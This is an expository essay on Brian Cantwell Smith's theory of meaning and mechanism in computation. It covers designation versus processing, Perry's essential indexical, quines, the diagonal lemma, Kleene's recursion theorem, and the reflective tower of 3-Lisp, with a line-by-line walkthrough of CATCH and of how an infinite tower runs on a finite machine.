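Smith argued that a processor that returns 6 for (+ 2 3) is wrong because the expression stands for five. If an expression stood for whatever the processor returned, every processor would be correct by definition. Without a prior Φ (a mapping from expressions to what they stand for), an observer can describe what a processor does but can't call it correct or incoherent.

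Giving incoherent answers is a different fault from giving a single wrong one. A processor might return 5 for (+ 2 3) and T for (= (+ 2 3) 6). Nothing in the behaviour itself is odd, since the machine receives two different lists and returns a structure for each. The answers conflict only because 5 and 6 stand for different numbers, = stands for equality and T stands for truth.

A defender of procedural semantics might say that a specification can provide the standard instead. If the specification states that + returns a numeral for the sum of its arguments, it relies on Φ, because sums are sums of numbers. If it is only a table pairing input marks with output marks, an engineer can check the machine against it without knowing any arithmetic, but has no standard for judging whether the table itself contains a mistake.

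Even a complete record of behaviour may fit two interpretations equally well. Consider an electronic component with two input wires and one output wire, whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high:

| Inputs | Output | If high means true | If high means false |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | true, true → true | false, false → false |
| high, low | low | true, false → false | false, true → true |
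| low, high | low | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| low, low | low | false, false → false | true, true → true |

The component computes "and" on the first interpretation and "or" on the second. The table covers every possible input, so observing this component further won't help us choose between the two interpretations.

Smith's own example was the Lisp atom NIL, which evaluates to itself and also stands for falsehood. Self-evaluation cannot be what makes NIL stand for falsehood, because T and 5 also evaluate to themselves. Lisp's conditional expressions are a much better candidate, since they take a different branch when a test returns NIL. But older Lisps also used NIL for the empty list. The processor handled the same structure in both cases, and programmers relied on the context to tell them whether it meant falsehood or the empty list.

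### Numbers cannot act on a machine

Smith returned to the argument in *Computational Reflections*, which MIT Press published in May 2026, after his death. The book treats computing as an interplay of meaning and mechanism. Mechanism concerns what can cause what, such as whether a device can respond to an input or trigger an action, while meaning concerns what the device's states are about. Alan Turing's paper on computable numbers opens by defining them as the real numbers whose decimal expressions are calculable by finite means. Smith finds both meaning and mechanism in this definition, because an expression has a meaning and a calculation needs a mechanism.

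Only something that acts on a machine can change its state, but the machine's symbols can stand for things that have no effect on its voltages, such as abstract numbers or a flight that has not yet left. The standards for judging the machine still depend on these things. A scheduling program has gone wrong if it puts an employee in two places at once, even if every circuit worked as its manufacturer intended. Smith therefore sees programming as a search for mechanisms that can be physically built and that also meet goals stated in terms of what their symbols mean.

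A program meant to list prime numbers might print 38. In base ten this is an error, because thirty-eight is two times nineteen. In base eleven, 38 stands for 3 × 11 + 8, or forty-one, which is prime.

| Number | In base ten | In base eleven | Prime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| eleven | 11 | 10 | yes |
| thirty-seven | 37 | 34 | yes |
| thirty-eight | 38 | 35 | no |
| forty-one | 41 | 38 | yes |

The printed marks and the electrical events that produced them are the same whichever number the marks stand for. Whether the program has a bug depends on that number, even though the number had no part in producing the marks.

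More of the program's output can narrow down which base it is using, but only if we assume that it is supposed to list primes. On that assumption, if it prints 11 after 7, it is presumably using base ten, because in base eleven 11 stands for twelve. If it prints 10 after 7, base eleven is the better guess. Without that assumption, if a program prints the base-ten primes up to 37 and then 38, its author may have wanted it to print exactly those numerals.

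In *Computational Reflections*, Smith makes a similar argument about the division between program and data. Suppose a computer's memory has two parts, one for the program and one for the data. Changing either part can change what the machine does, so Smith argues that nothing in the bit patterns makes one part the program. This is convincing about the patterns, but the hardware may still treat the two parts differently by fetching instructions from only one of them. Even that doesn't settle which part holds the program, because when a Lisp processor is itself a program, the user's Lisp program is part of the data it reads.

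In an endorsement on the book's Penguin Random House page, Terry Winograd applies its lesson to generative AI, which he says produces "coherent hallucinations from tokens" and does not represent lived meaning. The gap between meaning and mechanism does not by itself support so strong a conclusion. A payroll program's numerals stand for sums of money, even though printing a numeral doesn't determine what it stands for.

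### Use and inferential role

Those who think behaviour fixes meaning can object that Smith considers too little of it. Many philosophers hold that the meaning of a word is its role in reasoning, or more broadly its use. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, traces this view to Ludwig Wittgenstein and Wilfrid Sellars. He treats procedural semantics, whose proponents include Woods, as the version that arose separately in cognitive science. For example, someone who infers "A and B" from A together with B, and infers each of A and B from "A and B", seems to fully understand what "and" means.

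This approach can deal with the component that computes either "and" or "or". Suppose its output wire runs to a printer that types a sentence whenever the voltage is high, and people act on that sentence as the system's assertion. High voltage then functions as "true" in the wider system, so the interpretation in which it means "false" no longer fits. Likewise, two communities that both write 38 differ in behaviour if one counts out thirty-eight apples when it reads the numeral and the other counts out forty-one.

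Whether behaviour alone can fix meaning depends on how much counts as behaviour. Smith's argument works against the view that what a structure stands for is just what the processor does with it. It does not defeat a theory that also includes what people do with the output, what they count and how they correct one another. Such a theory can also explain mistakes. If every calculator had the same faulty rule for division, people could discover the fault by multiplying each answer by the divisor, because that check is part of how they use numerals.

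Some philosophers instead explain meaning by two factors, a symbol's role inside the head and its relation to the world. Block calls these two-factor theories. Smith's pair of relations is divided in much the same way, with Ψ internal and Φ connecting symbols to the world. Fodor went further and rejected inferential role altogether. On his account, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* describes it, the concepts that words express have no internal structure and get their content from informational relations to things in the environment. This is plausible for dogs, which can cause people to think of dogs, but much harder to apply to the number eight, which has no causal effect on anyone.

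Even where a system has links to the world, they may not be enough to fix meaning. *The “Fodor”-FODOR fallacy bites back*, a reply to Fodor and Ernest Lepore, cites Wittgenstein's remark that "That is called 'sepia'" helps a learner who already knows that "sepia" is a colour word. A learner who doesn't know this could take the word for the name of the object or its shape. Pointing at something helps to fix what a word stands for only once the word has some role in the language.

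### The intentions of designers and users

Another reply is that people supply Φ. Smith's own evidence for what Lisp expressions designate came from programmers, so perhaps 5 stands for five because its designers and users intend it to. Searle (2002) gives a reason to look outside the program. He argues that formal rules are not sufficient for meaning, since a person could follow a program for understanding Chinese without understanding a word of the language.

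Rapaport describes a demonstration that fits the reply well. A program directed a robot to pick up and stack blocks, and the robot failed to pick up one that was out of place. The program kept running "perfectly", and only someone who knew what the robot was for could call the missed block a failure.

In other cases it is less clear whose intentions count. The first time Rapaport used a spreadsheet, his teaching assistant told him to put numbers in two cells and a formula in a third. He followed the instructions without knowing that he was adding, so if the spreadsheet was adding, his intentions did not make it so, though the designers' or the assistant's might have. He also tells a story about the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who overheard chemists discussing a difficult molecular structure and thought they were talking about lattice theory. De Bruijn gave them a solution about lattices,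 which they understood as being about molecules. The same words worked under both interpretations, and there was no special reason to treat either side's intentions as the right ones.

This reply does not threaten the independence of Φ, because on this view what a structure stands for still comes from somewhere other than the processing. But the reply does not explain how the designers' own thoughts come to be about numbers. If human minds also work by processing internal structures, the question of Φ arises again for those structures. If they work in some other way, as Searle believes, he and his supporters need to explain how.

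Designers' intentions are also less able to explain what symbols mean when a program creates symbols for its own parts as it runs. A 2-Lisp program can build a handle for a structure that did not exist a moment earlier and that no programmer thought about. The designers can only have intended the general rule that every handle stands for the structure it quotes.

### Whether designation explains anything

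The most deflationary reply is that Φ explains nothing. Smith himself held that the processor responds only to the form of structures and that what they designate changes nothing in the machine. Anyone who knows the circuits and the input can predict the output without mentioning numbers. *Representation in classical computational theories* argues that philosophers' understanding of beliefs has largely shaped the importance they give to representations in computational theories, which may be one reason people think Φ is needed. Daniel Friedman and Mitchell Wand also built a form of reflection without Smith's semantics, so the machinery can evidently work without a theory of designation.

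This is correct as a claim about causes, but some questions about machines are not about what caused a particular output. When someone presses 2, +, 3 and = on a calculator, a description of the circuits explains why the segments that form a 5 light up. It does not explain what the calculator has in common with an abacus, which has no circuits. Both are adding devices because, under an assignment of numbers to their states, the final state stands for the sum of the numbers entered. Fodor similarly thought that the laws of psychology concern what mental states are about, while the mechanisms that sustain those laws are computational.

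A sceptic can accept all this and still insist that "adding device" is only a convenient label that people apply to certain machines. Whether the sceptic is right may matter little for an abacus, but it matters more for a system that describes itself, because the system may act on a false description. A debugger, a tool that reports what another program is doing, can display the wrong line number and run as smoothly as one that displays the right number. To call its report wrong, we must first be able to say which line the report is about.

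## How a system can refer to itself

A program that reports on itself needs a way to refer to itself, and the options differ in what they provide. In one hypothetical warehouse, fifty robots run the same control program, and the owners call one of them R7.

| Form | R7's version | What it gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | "R7" | Access to every record under that name | That the records are about the robot reading them |
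| Indexical | "I", "here", "now" | Reference to whichever robot uses it, at the place and time of use | Everything else about the robot |
| Quotation of its own text | A copy of the control program | Every instruction the robot can follow | The step it has reached |
| Description of its present state | "Battery at 5 per cent, carrying crate 12" | Facts that bear on its next action | Whether they will still hold a moment later |

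People use the term "self-reference" for all of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it both to language and to a person who says "I", but covers the second in other entries, such as those on self-knowledge. Two works share the title *Varieties of Self-Reference*. Smith (1986) wrote one for a conference on reasoning about knowledge, and Bartlett (1987) wrote the other, which lists forms of self-reference from logic, linguistics, artificial intelligence and physics.

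An *indexical* is a word whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. Bartlett summarises three accounts of such words. Charles Sanders Peirce held that they refer relative to the speaker. Bertrand Russell tried to reduce them all to "this". Hans Reichenbach called them *token-reflexive*. A token is a single physical occurrence of a word, and on his account each token of "I" refers to the person who utters it. This account fits computers well. All fifty robots store the same word "I", but each produces its own tokens of it, so the word can refer to fifty different machines.

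### The shopper and the trail of sugar

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with each lap, until he realised he was that shopper. He had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. That belief was true and about him, but he kept walking. He stopped to rearrange the sack only when he came to believe what he would have expressed as "I am making a mess".

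Perry's belief that John Perry was making a mess explains why he stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry. If he had thought he was Charles de Gaulle, the news that de Gaulle was making a mess would have stopped him just as well. A more detailed description doesn't help. He might have thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, but he would still have needed the belief "I am that philosopher". He might also have shaved and gone to a different store, then forgotten both. The description would not have fitted him, but "I am making a mess" would still have been true.

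A person can see himself without realizing that he is the person he sees. Perry imagines mirrors at the ends of the aisle. He sees his reflection and takes it for someone else. He points and says, correctly, "he is making a mess", and then pushes his cart faster to catch the man.

"Now" and "here" create the same difficulty. A professor believes all morning that a meeting starts at noon, but at noon he doesn't leave his office until he believes that it starts now. Two lost campers can believe every sentence in their guidebook and still disagree about which lake is in front of them.

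Some philosophers would solve the problem by changing what counts as the thing believed. One proposal is that "I am making a mess" expresses something that is true for one person at one time and false for another. This does not pick out Perry's new belief, because any other shopper could also believe that it was true for Perry. Another proposal is that Perry came to believe a special proposition that only he could express. Perry admitted that he had no decisive argument against such propositions, but he believed only in "a common actual world" and did not think his example required them.

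John Perry's solution separates what a person believes from the state in which they believe it. All shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are in the same belief state, which leads each of them to check their own cart, although each has a belief about a different person. Anyone can believe that Perry is making a mess, but only Perry can believe it by being in that state. To keep the same belief over time, a person also has to change states. A professor's state goes from "the meeting will begin" to "the meeting is beginning" to "the meeting has begun", and the appropriate actions are to prepare, then go, then apologize. Rip Van Winkle's states did not change during his twenty years asleep, so he woke with the false belief that he was a young man.

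In Smith's terms, "the shopper with the torn sack" and "I" had the same designation (Φ) for Perry but different consequences for what he did (Ψ). A rule that preserves only designation can therefore lose those consequences. If the context includes who is speaking, "I" fails 2-Lisp's test of context-independence for normal forms, so a processor that applied the test to English would have to replace "I" with something like "John Perry". That would preserve the designation but remove the part of the belief that made Perry stop.

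Some philosophers doubt that indexicals are special. *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* quotes Cappelen and Dever's 2013 book *The Inessential Indexical*, whose stated goal is to show that "the entire topic is an illusion". One reason for doubt is that ordinary names cause similar trouble. For example, an admirer of Mark Twain might ignore a man who introduces himself as Samuel Clemens. But the belief the admirer lacks, that Clemens is Twain, contains no indexical, whereas the missing belief in Perry's case is "I am John Perry", which contains "I". In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) still maintains that some indexicals are essential, at least in the sense he had in mind in 1979.

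Machines give a better reason for doubt. An engineer could connect the name "R7" directly to one robot's battery sensor and motors, so that the record "R7's battery is at 5 per cent" sends that robot to its charger. "R7" always refers to the same robot, so it is not an indexical, but here it guides the robot's actions just as "I" would. The connection between a symbol and the system's own sensors and motors seems to be what guides action. The shifting reference of "I" is useful for a different reason, because it lets the same program run on all fifty robots. In *The roots of self-awareness*, Anderson and Perlis also focus on a symbol's effects, and base their definition of self-representation on the motivational properties that a self-representing token must have. They give the perception of one's own body a supporting role in living things.

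### A program that prints itself

Perry's example begins with one fact about the shopper, but a program can obtain its entire text without reading a file or receiving it from a user. The program can't contain its full text in quotation marks, because a quotation is longer than what it quotes, so the program would have to be longer than itself.

The solution is to store part of the text and use that part twice. *Categorical Pairs and the Indicative Shift* (2011) contains a miniature version. An operator E takes the quotation of an expression and produces the expression followed by its quotation:

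E"A" → A"A"

Applied to its own quotation, it gives:

E"E" → E"E"

The result is the expression we started with, although neither half contains the whole.

To do the same in Lisp, we first need a function that takes any text X and returns the list (X (QUOTE X)). Given CAR, for example, it should return (CAR (QUOTE CAR)). The function LIST makes a list from the values of its arguments, and (QUOTE QUOTE) mentions the symbol QUOTE without using it. With these, we can write the function, which it will be convenient to call the builder, as follows:

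`(LAMBDA (X) (LIST X (LIST (QUOTE QUOTE) X)))`

The final step is to apply the builder to its own text:

`((LAMBDA (X) (LIST X (LIST (QUOTE QUOTE) X))) (QUOTE (LAMBDA (X) (LIST X (LIST (QUOTE QUOTE) X)))))`

EVAL processes the argument first. Because of the QUOTE, it returns the builder's text without running it, and that text becomes the value of X. The inner LIST then quotes the text, and the outer LIST puts the unquoted text in front. The result is the builder followed by its quotation, which is the whole program.

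Programmers call such a program a *quine*, after Willard Van Orman Quine. It needs only quotation and the ability to build lists, and it can do more with its text than print it. The function LENGTH counts the elements of a list, so we can put it around the outer LIST in both halves:

`((LAMBDA (X) (LENGTH (LIST X (LIST (QUOTE QUOTE) X)))) (QUOTE (LAMBDA (X) (LENGTH (LIST X (LIST (QUOTE QUOTE) X))))))`

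This program reconstructs its own text, counts the elements and returns 2, one for the builder and one for its quotation.

### The diagonal lemma

The paradoxes that logicians found around 1900 made them wary of self-reference. Bartlett (1992) recounts in *Reflexivity* that, for a time, avoiding self-reference seemed like a possible way to avoid the paradoxes. This is difficult because any theory with a modest amount of arithmetic contains sentences that refer to themselves, whether or not its designers wanted them, as the *diagonal lemma* shows.

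The lemma relies on a *Gödel numbering*, which gives every formula its own number so that a mechanical procedure can convert formulas to numbers and back. The numeral for a formula's number serves as the formula's name, and we write ⌜A⌝ for the name of A. Let F(x) be any formula with one open place, such as "x is even", which becomes a sentence when a numeral replaces x.

Suppose a theory T can prove the correct value of every computable function for each particular input. The diagonal lemma states that for every formula F(x) there is a sentence G such that

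T proves: G ↔ F(⌜G⌝)

The sign ↔ means "if and only if". T proves that the two sides are equivalent, but it may not be able to prove either one.

In the proof, a function d acts as the builder. Given the number of a formula A(x), it returns the number of A(⌜A⌝), the sentence formed by substituting A's own name for x. This takes only decoding, substitution and encoding, so d is computable. To keep the formulas short, we assume that T has a symbol for d. Without one, a longer formula can express d.

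1. Let B(x) be the formula F(d(x)).
2. Let G be the sentence B(⌜B⌝). Written out, G is F(d(⌜B⌝)).
3. By the definition of d, d(⌜B⌝) is the number of B(⌜B⌝), and that sentence is G.
4. T can prove the values of d, so it proves d(⌜B⌝) = ⌜G⌝.
5. T can replace equals with equals, so it proves F(d(⌜B⌝)) ↔ F(⌜G⌝). The left side is G.

T can settle some of these sentences by calculation. For example, if F(x) is "x is even", then G amounts to the claim that its own number is even. But if F(x) is "the sentence with number x has no proof in T", then G is Gödel's sentence of 1931.

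Suppose T had a truth predicate, meaning a formula True(x) for which T could prove True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every sentence A. If F(x) is "not True(x)", the lemma gives a sentence G for which T proves G ↔ not True(⌜G⌝). T would then also prove that G is equivalent to its own negation, so T would be inconsistent. Tarski's hierarchy of languages avoids this contradiction. Similar choices of F lead to the Knower paradox, about knowledge, and Löb's theorem, about proof.

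Gödel's sentence G is ordinarily interpreted as a statement about numbers. It refers to itself only under a particular numbering of sentences. Under a different numbering, the same string of symbols might refer to another formula or to none, but the proof in T would still be valid. G's self-reference therefore depends on a numbering that nothing in the processing of the symbols provides.

### Kleene's recursion theorem

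Stephen Kleene's *second recursion theorem* does for programs what the diagonal lemma does for sentences. In *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion*, Kavvos (2017) says the theorem gives a program access to its own code, and treats both results as examples of fixed points.

The theorem states that for every computable function g(x, y) there is a program e such that, for every input y,

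e(y) = g(e, y)

The program e is running on the left, while its text is a piece of data on the right. If g gives no result for some input, e runs forever on it. In practice, the theorem lets a programmer write any program as though it began with the line "let x be the text of this program".

The proof needs a way to fix one of a program's inputs in advance. Let s(p, x) be the text of a program that, on input y, does what p does on inputs x and y. Producing this text only requires adding a line to p that sets its first input to x.

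1. Let b be a program that, on inputs x and y, computes g(s(x, x), y).
2. Let e be s(b, b).
3. On input y, e does what b does on the inputs b and y, which is to compute g(s(b, b), y).
4. Since s(b, b) is e, the result is g(e, y).

If g(x, y) returns x, then e ignores its input and prints itself. A more useful g returns 1 when y is 0, and otherwise runs the program x on y − 1 and multiplies the result by y. The theorem then provides a program e for which e(3) = 3 × e(2) = 3 × 2 × e(1) = 3 × 2 × 1 × e(0) = 6. This program computes factorials by running its own text, even if the programming language has no other way for a procedure to call itself.

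The theorem also implies that no program can always determine correctly whether a given program will halt on a given input. Suppose such a predictor existed. Let g(x, y) apply it to x and y, then run forever if the prediction is "halts" and halt if it is "runs forever". By the theorem, there is a program e that computes g(e, y) on every input y. Then e does the opposite of what the predictor returns for e and y, which contradicts the assumption that the predictor is always correct.

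### What the text leaves out

The factorial program has the same text whether it is working on 3 or on 300, and whether it has just started or is about to finish, so the text does not record the current multiplication or the result so far. A program with its own text and input could simulate its run from the beginning to work out its state after, say, a thousand steps. But the simulation takes steps too, and by the time it reaches the thousandth, the real run has moved on. If the program has also taken readings from a clock or a camera, it would need a record of them, which the text does not contain.

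A system can also have its own text without being able to identify it as its own. Let P be the self-printing Lisp program. The expression (QUOTE P), with P written out in full, is a different program that returns exactly the same list. Nothing in the list shows whether it is the text of the program that returned it or of another program.

A programmer can store the text under the name SELF, and the recursion theorem guarantees that the label is correct. But the label has no effect unless some rule connects it to what the program does. Suppose R7 deduces from its text that any robot running this program will stall when its battery falls below 5 per cent. Even with a low battery reading, it could hold that conclusion and still drive past the charger, much as Perry pushed his cart past the sugar. Smith made a related point about Lisp, that reasoning requires both reference and a theory that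 makes sense of what one refers to. With only its text, R7 could count or copy the instructions, but to predict what they will make it do, it needs an account of how the processor executes them.

The text also fits all fifty robots, so R7 cannot use it to work out which one it is. People can be in a similar position. Perry (2023), in *On Knowing Who I Am*, retells Hector-Neri Castañeda's story of a soldier who performs heroic deeds in a battle and then loses his memory through an injury. He could later read and believe every account of the hero without suspecting that he was reading about himself. He could still say "I am thirsty" and reach for a glass.

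A stored text can also become out of date. Suppose a programmer changes X to Y throughout the first half of the self-printing program but leaves the quoted half alone. The program still runs, but it prints the old text, with X in both halves. It no longer prints itself because it lacks a causal connection to its description of itself. With such a connection, a change in either one would also change the other.

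## Self-description tied to the running process

A stored copy of its own text is of limited use to a program, because the copy omits the current step and can go out of date. Smith wanted a running program to be able to get an accurate description of what it was doing, change that description and carry on in the new way. He set three requirements:

- The system must contain an account of itself, in terms it can reason with.
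- The account must have a causal connection to the system in both directions.
- The system needs a suitable vantage point, far enough from its own activity to examine it safely and close enough to see the important details.

His main example is a canoeist who capsizes in rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. She needs to know what she was doing when the canoe tipped over, and a name for herself or a general description of how she paddles won't tell her that. Thinking of a better technique helps only if it changes how she paddles once she is back on the water. She can do this thinking on the bank, where she isn't also trying to stay afloat.

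Smith says that a system whose account of itself has no causal connection to its behaviour is like a drunk who talks about the evils of drink without realising that what he says applies to him. He wanted a connection like the one in a magic kingdom where you could get the recipe from any cake and a cake from any recipe. The self-referring sentences of logic have no such connection, because a mathematical system doesn't run and so has no behaviour to change.

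Debuggers already met these requirements to some extent. A debugger pauses a program and shows which procedures are in progress and what values the variables have. It reads this from *stack frames*, the records the machine keeps of unfinished procedure calls. The machine uses the same records to run the program, so they are always available and accurate. The debugger can also write to them, so if the user changes a variable from 7 to 8, the program resumes with 8.

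The weak part was the position from which debuggers examined a program. Some debuggers kept their own frames among the program's, and Smith describes how programmers made them work carefully around these frames to avoid clashes. The format of the frames also depended on the implementation of the language, whereas Smith wanted a description in terms of the language itself.

### Environment and continuation

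For this description, Smith used two parts of the context from his definition of Σ: the environment, which holds the variable bindings, and the continuation, which is the rest of the computation. In *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed*, Wand and Friedman (1988) describe a continuation as a function that takes the current expression's result and finishes the entire computation.

Suppose a processor is working through (+ 2 (* 3 X)) and has reached X, whose binding is 5. The environment pairs X with 5 and also holds the bindings of + and *. The continuation is a function k that multiplies its input by three, adds two and prints the result:

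k(v) = print(2 + 3 × v)

The processor looks up X and calls k with 5, so the machine prints 17. A program with access to k could call it with 10 instead, and the machine would print 32. The program could also skip the call to k, and then neither the multiplication nor the addition would happen.

Every Lisp processor keeps track of this information somehow, but an ordinary Lisp program has no way to get at it.

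### A Lisp processor written in Lisp

A *metacircular processor* is a program that processes programs in the language in which its author wrote it. Jim des Rivières worked on 3-Lisp with Smith at Xerox. Des Rivières (1983), in *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, defines such a program as an expression of the language that designates the function the language's processor computes. Smith's version centres on the procedure NORMALISE, which takes a structure, an environment and a continuation. It distinguishes four cases:

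| Structure | What NORMALISE does |
|---|---|
| A numeral or other normal form | Passes it unchanged to the continuation |
| A variable | Looks it up in the environment and passes its binding to the continuation |
| A rail | Normalises the elements from left to right and passes on a rail of the results |
| A procedure with arguments | Normalises the procedure and then the arguments, and applies the one to the other |

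In the last case, a primitive procedure such as + produces its result at once. For a user-defined procedure, NORMALISE extends the environment stored in the closure with bindings for the arguments, then normalises the body in the extended environment.

These are the same steps that the built-in processor takes, so running a program through NORMALISE gives the same result as running it directly. Smith writes this as

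P(MCP) = P

P is the built-in processor, MCP is the text of the metacircular processor, and P(MCP) is the processor we get when P runs that text. The equals sign means the two processors behave alike, apart from the time they take.

The program still can't define the language. Its text does nothing until a processor runs it, and a reader must already know how Lisp works to tell what it would do. Smith gives both as reasons for using the word "circular".

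A metacircular processor provides the account that Smith's first requirement calls for, but it has no causal connection to the processor running it. The equation above holds only for complete runs. If P binds X to 5 halfway through a program, and the program then uses the metacircular processor to look up X, the metacircular processor searches the environment it received as an argument, which does not contain P's binding. Similarly, when a program running under the metacircular processor executes a command to quit, the program ends but the metacircular processor does not. A program can use the metacircular processor to run other programs, or a fresh copy of itself, but not to inspect the run in progress.

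The designer of a metacircular processor must also decide how much of the state to represent. Many early versions passed the environment explicitly but did not represent the continuation. When such a processor called itself to work on an argument, the underlying machine stored the return point. Smith calls such a feature *absorbed*, meaning that the account relies on it without describing it. Logicians do the same when they explain that "p and q" is true if p is true *and* q is true. A reflective language that absorbed the continuation would let programs inspect their variables but give them no control over what happens next. Smith therefore started from a version that makes both the environment and the continuation explicit.

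### The reflective tower

In a hypothetical dialect called 2-Lisp/1, the built-in processor runs the metacircular processor, which runs the user's program. In 2-Lisp/2, a second copy of the metacircular processor runs the first, and 2-Lisp/n has n copies. All these dialects give the same answers as 2-Lisp, only more slowly. 3-Lisp is essentially the limit of this series as n goes to infinity, with one change to the metacircular processor. The result is a *reflective tower*, an unlimited series of processors, each running the one below it.

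The user's program is at level 0, the processor that runs it is at level 1, and so on. All the processors run the same code in the same language, but each has its own environment and continuation.

The change that Smith made concerns *reflective procedures*, which programmers define with LAMBDA REFLECT instead of LAMBDA SIMPLE. When NORMALISE finds that a procedure is reflective, it doesn't process the arguments or the procedure's body. It calls the procedure as though it were part of the processor's own program:

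`(↓(de-reflect proc!) args env cont)`

Here `proc!` designates the procedure's closure. DE-REFLECT removes the mark that makes the closure reflective, so that calling it won't cause another jump, and the down arrow maps the closure to the procedure it designates. The procedure always receives its unprocessed arguments and the environment and continuation of the program that called it. Smith says this line alone produces the full tower.

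The procedure is part of a level-0 program, but it runs at level 1, beside the code that is processing that program. It receives the environment and continuation that the processor is using, so they describe the program's state at the moment of the call. Whatever the procedure passes to the continuation determines how the program proceeds, so the causal connection runs in both directions. The separation between levels provides the vantage point, because level 2 keeps the procedure's own variables and unfinished steps, which therefore can't get mixed up with those of the program below.

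One of Smith's examples is a procedure called THREE, which takes no arguments:

`(lambda reflect [[] env cont] (cont '3))`

THREE ignores the environment and passes '3 to the continuation, so (+ 11 (THREE)) returns 14. The result needs the quote mark because code at level 1 refers to the structures of the program below, so THREE has to pass a name for the numeral 3.

Another procedure, QUIT, returns a value without calling the continuation, and this ends the processor at level 1. *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* (des Rivières and Smith, 1984), which grew out of the 1983 summary, shows what happens at the terminal. The prompt has the form `1>`, where the number is the processor's level. After the user types (QUIT), the reply comes from level 2, and the next prompt is `2>`. Typing (QUIT) again leads to level 3. From there the user can start a new level 1, or one numbered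 2001, because the numbers are only labels.

One extra level is enough to inspect a program, but a reflective procedure is itself a program, and someone may need to debug it. With only one extra level, the code doing the inspecting could not examine its own state. In 3-Lisp, reflective procedures can call other reflective procedures, with no limit on the number of levels.

### CATCH, line by line

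Programmers sometimes need to abandon a calculation from deep inside it and return an answer at once. Many Lisps provide a built-in operation for this, called CATCH. In 3-Lisp a user can define it, as in this version of Smith's code with shorter variable names:

```
1  (define CATCH
2    (lambda reflect [[exit body] env k]
3      (normalise body
4        (bind exit
5          ↑(lambda reflect [[answer] env2 k2]
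6             (normalise answer env2 k))
7          env)
8        k)))
```

The expression (+ 2 (CATCH PUNT (* 3 (PUNT 15)))) should return 17. PUNT is the user's name for the exit, and it sends 15 straight out of the CATCH without multiplying it by three.

1. The level-1 processor normalises 2 and then reaches the CATCH expression. It finds that CATCH is reflective and calls it at level 1.
2. Line 2 names what CATCH receives. EXIT designates the atom PUNT, and BODY designates the expression (* 3 (PUNT 15)), which nobody has processed yet. ENV designates the current environment. K is the continuation, which adds the result to 2 and prints the sum.
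3. Lines 4 to 7 build a new environment. It matches ENV except that PUNT now has a binding, the closure of the small reflective procedure in lines 5 and 6. The up arrow is there because an environment pairs atoms with structures, so it needs the closure and not the function that the closure designates.
4. Lines 3 and 8 tell the processor to normalise the body in the new environment and send the result to K. If the body never used PUNT, its result would reach the addition in the normal way.
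5. Working on the body, the processor normalises 3 and reaches (PUNT 15). It looks up PUNT, finds a reflective procedure and calls that at level 1 too.
6. In line 5, ANSWER designates the numeral 15, and ENV2 designates the environment inside the body. K2 is the continuation at that point, which would multiply the result by three and pass the product to K.
7. Line 6 normalises the answer and sends it to K. Nothing ever calls K2, so the multiplication doesn't happen. K adds 15 to 2, and the machine prints 17.

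With K2 in place of K in line 6, PUNT would have no special effect and the answer would be 47.

Users can define IF in a similar way. It receives a test and two branches, all unprocessed. It normalises the test with a continuation that chooses one of the branches, and then normalises only that branch. An ordinary procedure couldn't do this, because Lisp would process both branches before calling it. Smith also defines QUOTE and LAMBDA. But the processor's own code uses IF, so it is unclear how any level could start unless another were already running.

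### How an infinite tower runs on a finite machine

Des Rivières and Smith solved this problem by noticing that most levels do the same thing. Level 1 processes the user's program, which could be anything. Level 2 processes the code of level 1, which is normally the standard processor program, and every level above it processes the same code. They call a level *boring* if it processes only this standard code.

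They then define a program's *degree of introspection* as the smallest number m such that every level above m is boring. A normal program has degree 1. A program that uses the CATCH defined above has degree 2, because level 1 runs the user's code for CATCH, so level 2 has to process something new.

Suppose an engineer has written a conventional processor, G, in some other language, and G can run only programs of degree 1. G can still handle a program of degree 2 by running one copy of the standard processor program, which then runs the user's program. In general, n − 1 copies are enough for a program of degree n.

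We can't expect to know the degree in advance, but G can start with a degree of 1. If it reaches a reflective procedure that it can't handle, it restarts the whole computation with an extra copy in between, and repeats this as often as necessary. To avoid printing a message twice or asking the user the same question again, it records its input and output and replays them. The method works for any program of finite degree. A program that keeps climbing forever will never finish, just like an ordinary procedure that keeps calling itself.

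Restarting is wasteful, and each extra copy can make the program run many times more slowly. A better method is for G to move up a level mid-run. When G reaches the user's reflective procedure, it constructs the state that level 2 would have had if it had been running from the start, and continues from there. G already has the procedure and its arguments, and the procedure's closure supplies the environment. The continuation at level 2 is harder to construct, because level 2 never ran and nothing recorded what it had left to do.

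As des Rivières and Smith explain, G can build this continuation from scratch because the main procedures in Smith's processor program call one another only as their last step. When NORMALISE calls REDUCE, which handles procedure applications, NORMALISE has nothing left to do, so level 2 has nothing to store about it. However long level 1 has been running, the continuation at level 2 is still the one it started with, which prints a result at level 2's prompt and waits for more input.

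The implementation therefore creates a level's continuation only when a program first needs it. At the start, all it stores for the levels above level 1 is the number of the next level to create, which is 2. If a program reaches level 2, G creates the continuation for it and changes the number to 3.

G also moves back down when it can. When CATCH calls NORMALISE on the body, G normalises it directly instead of running the text of NORMALISE. It first saves the continuation of the level it is leaving, because the user's code may have called NORMALISE in the middle of another task that needs the result. Lisp systems already did something similar when they switched between compiled procedures, which the machine runs directly, and uncompiled ones, which it runs through EVAL.

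The built-in versions of NORMALISE, REDUCE, IF and a few other procedures also determine how the levels start. Des Rivières and Smith selected them so that any program of finite degree eventually reaches a level where G can do the work itself. Smith reported that the complete implementation was about 50 lines of 2-Lisp.

### What stays out of reach

A reflective procedure can inspect the environment and continuation of the program below it, but not the activity that runs that program. Smith called this activity the agency or *anima* of the computation, and no structure in 3-Lisp designates it. Going up a level doesn't change this, because a program at level 2 gets the environment and continuation of level 1 only as more structures, which some other process is reading. Smith explained that he had no theory of what a process is, and so nothing to embed in the language.

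He also left open whether the levels all run at once. One can think of 3-Lisp as an infinite series of simultaneous processors or as a single process that moves between levels, and both descriptions predict the same behaviour. On the actual machine, only the processor G runs, and its own state never appears in the tower.

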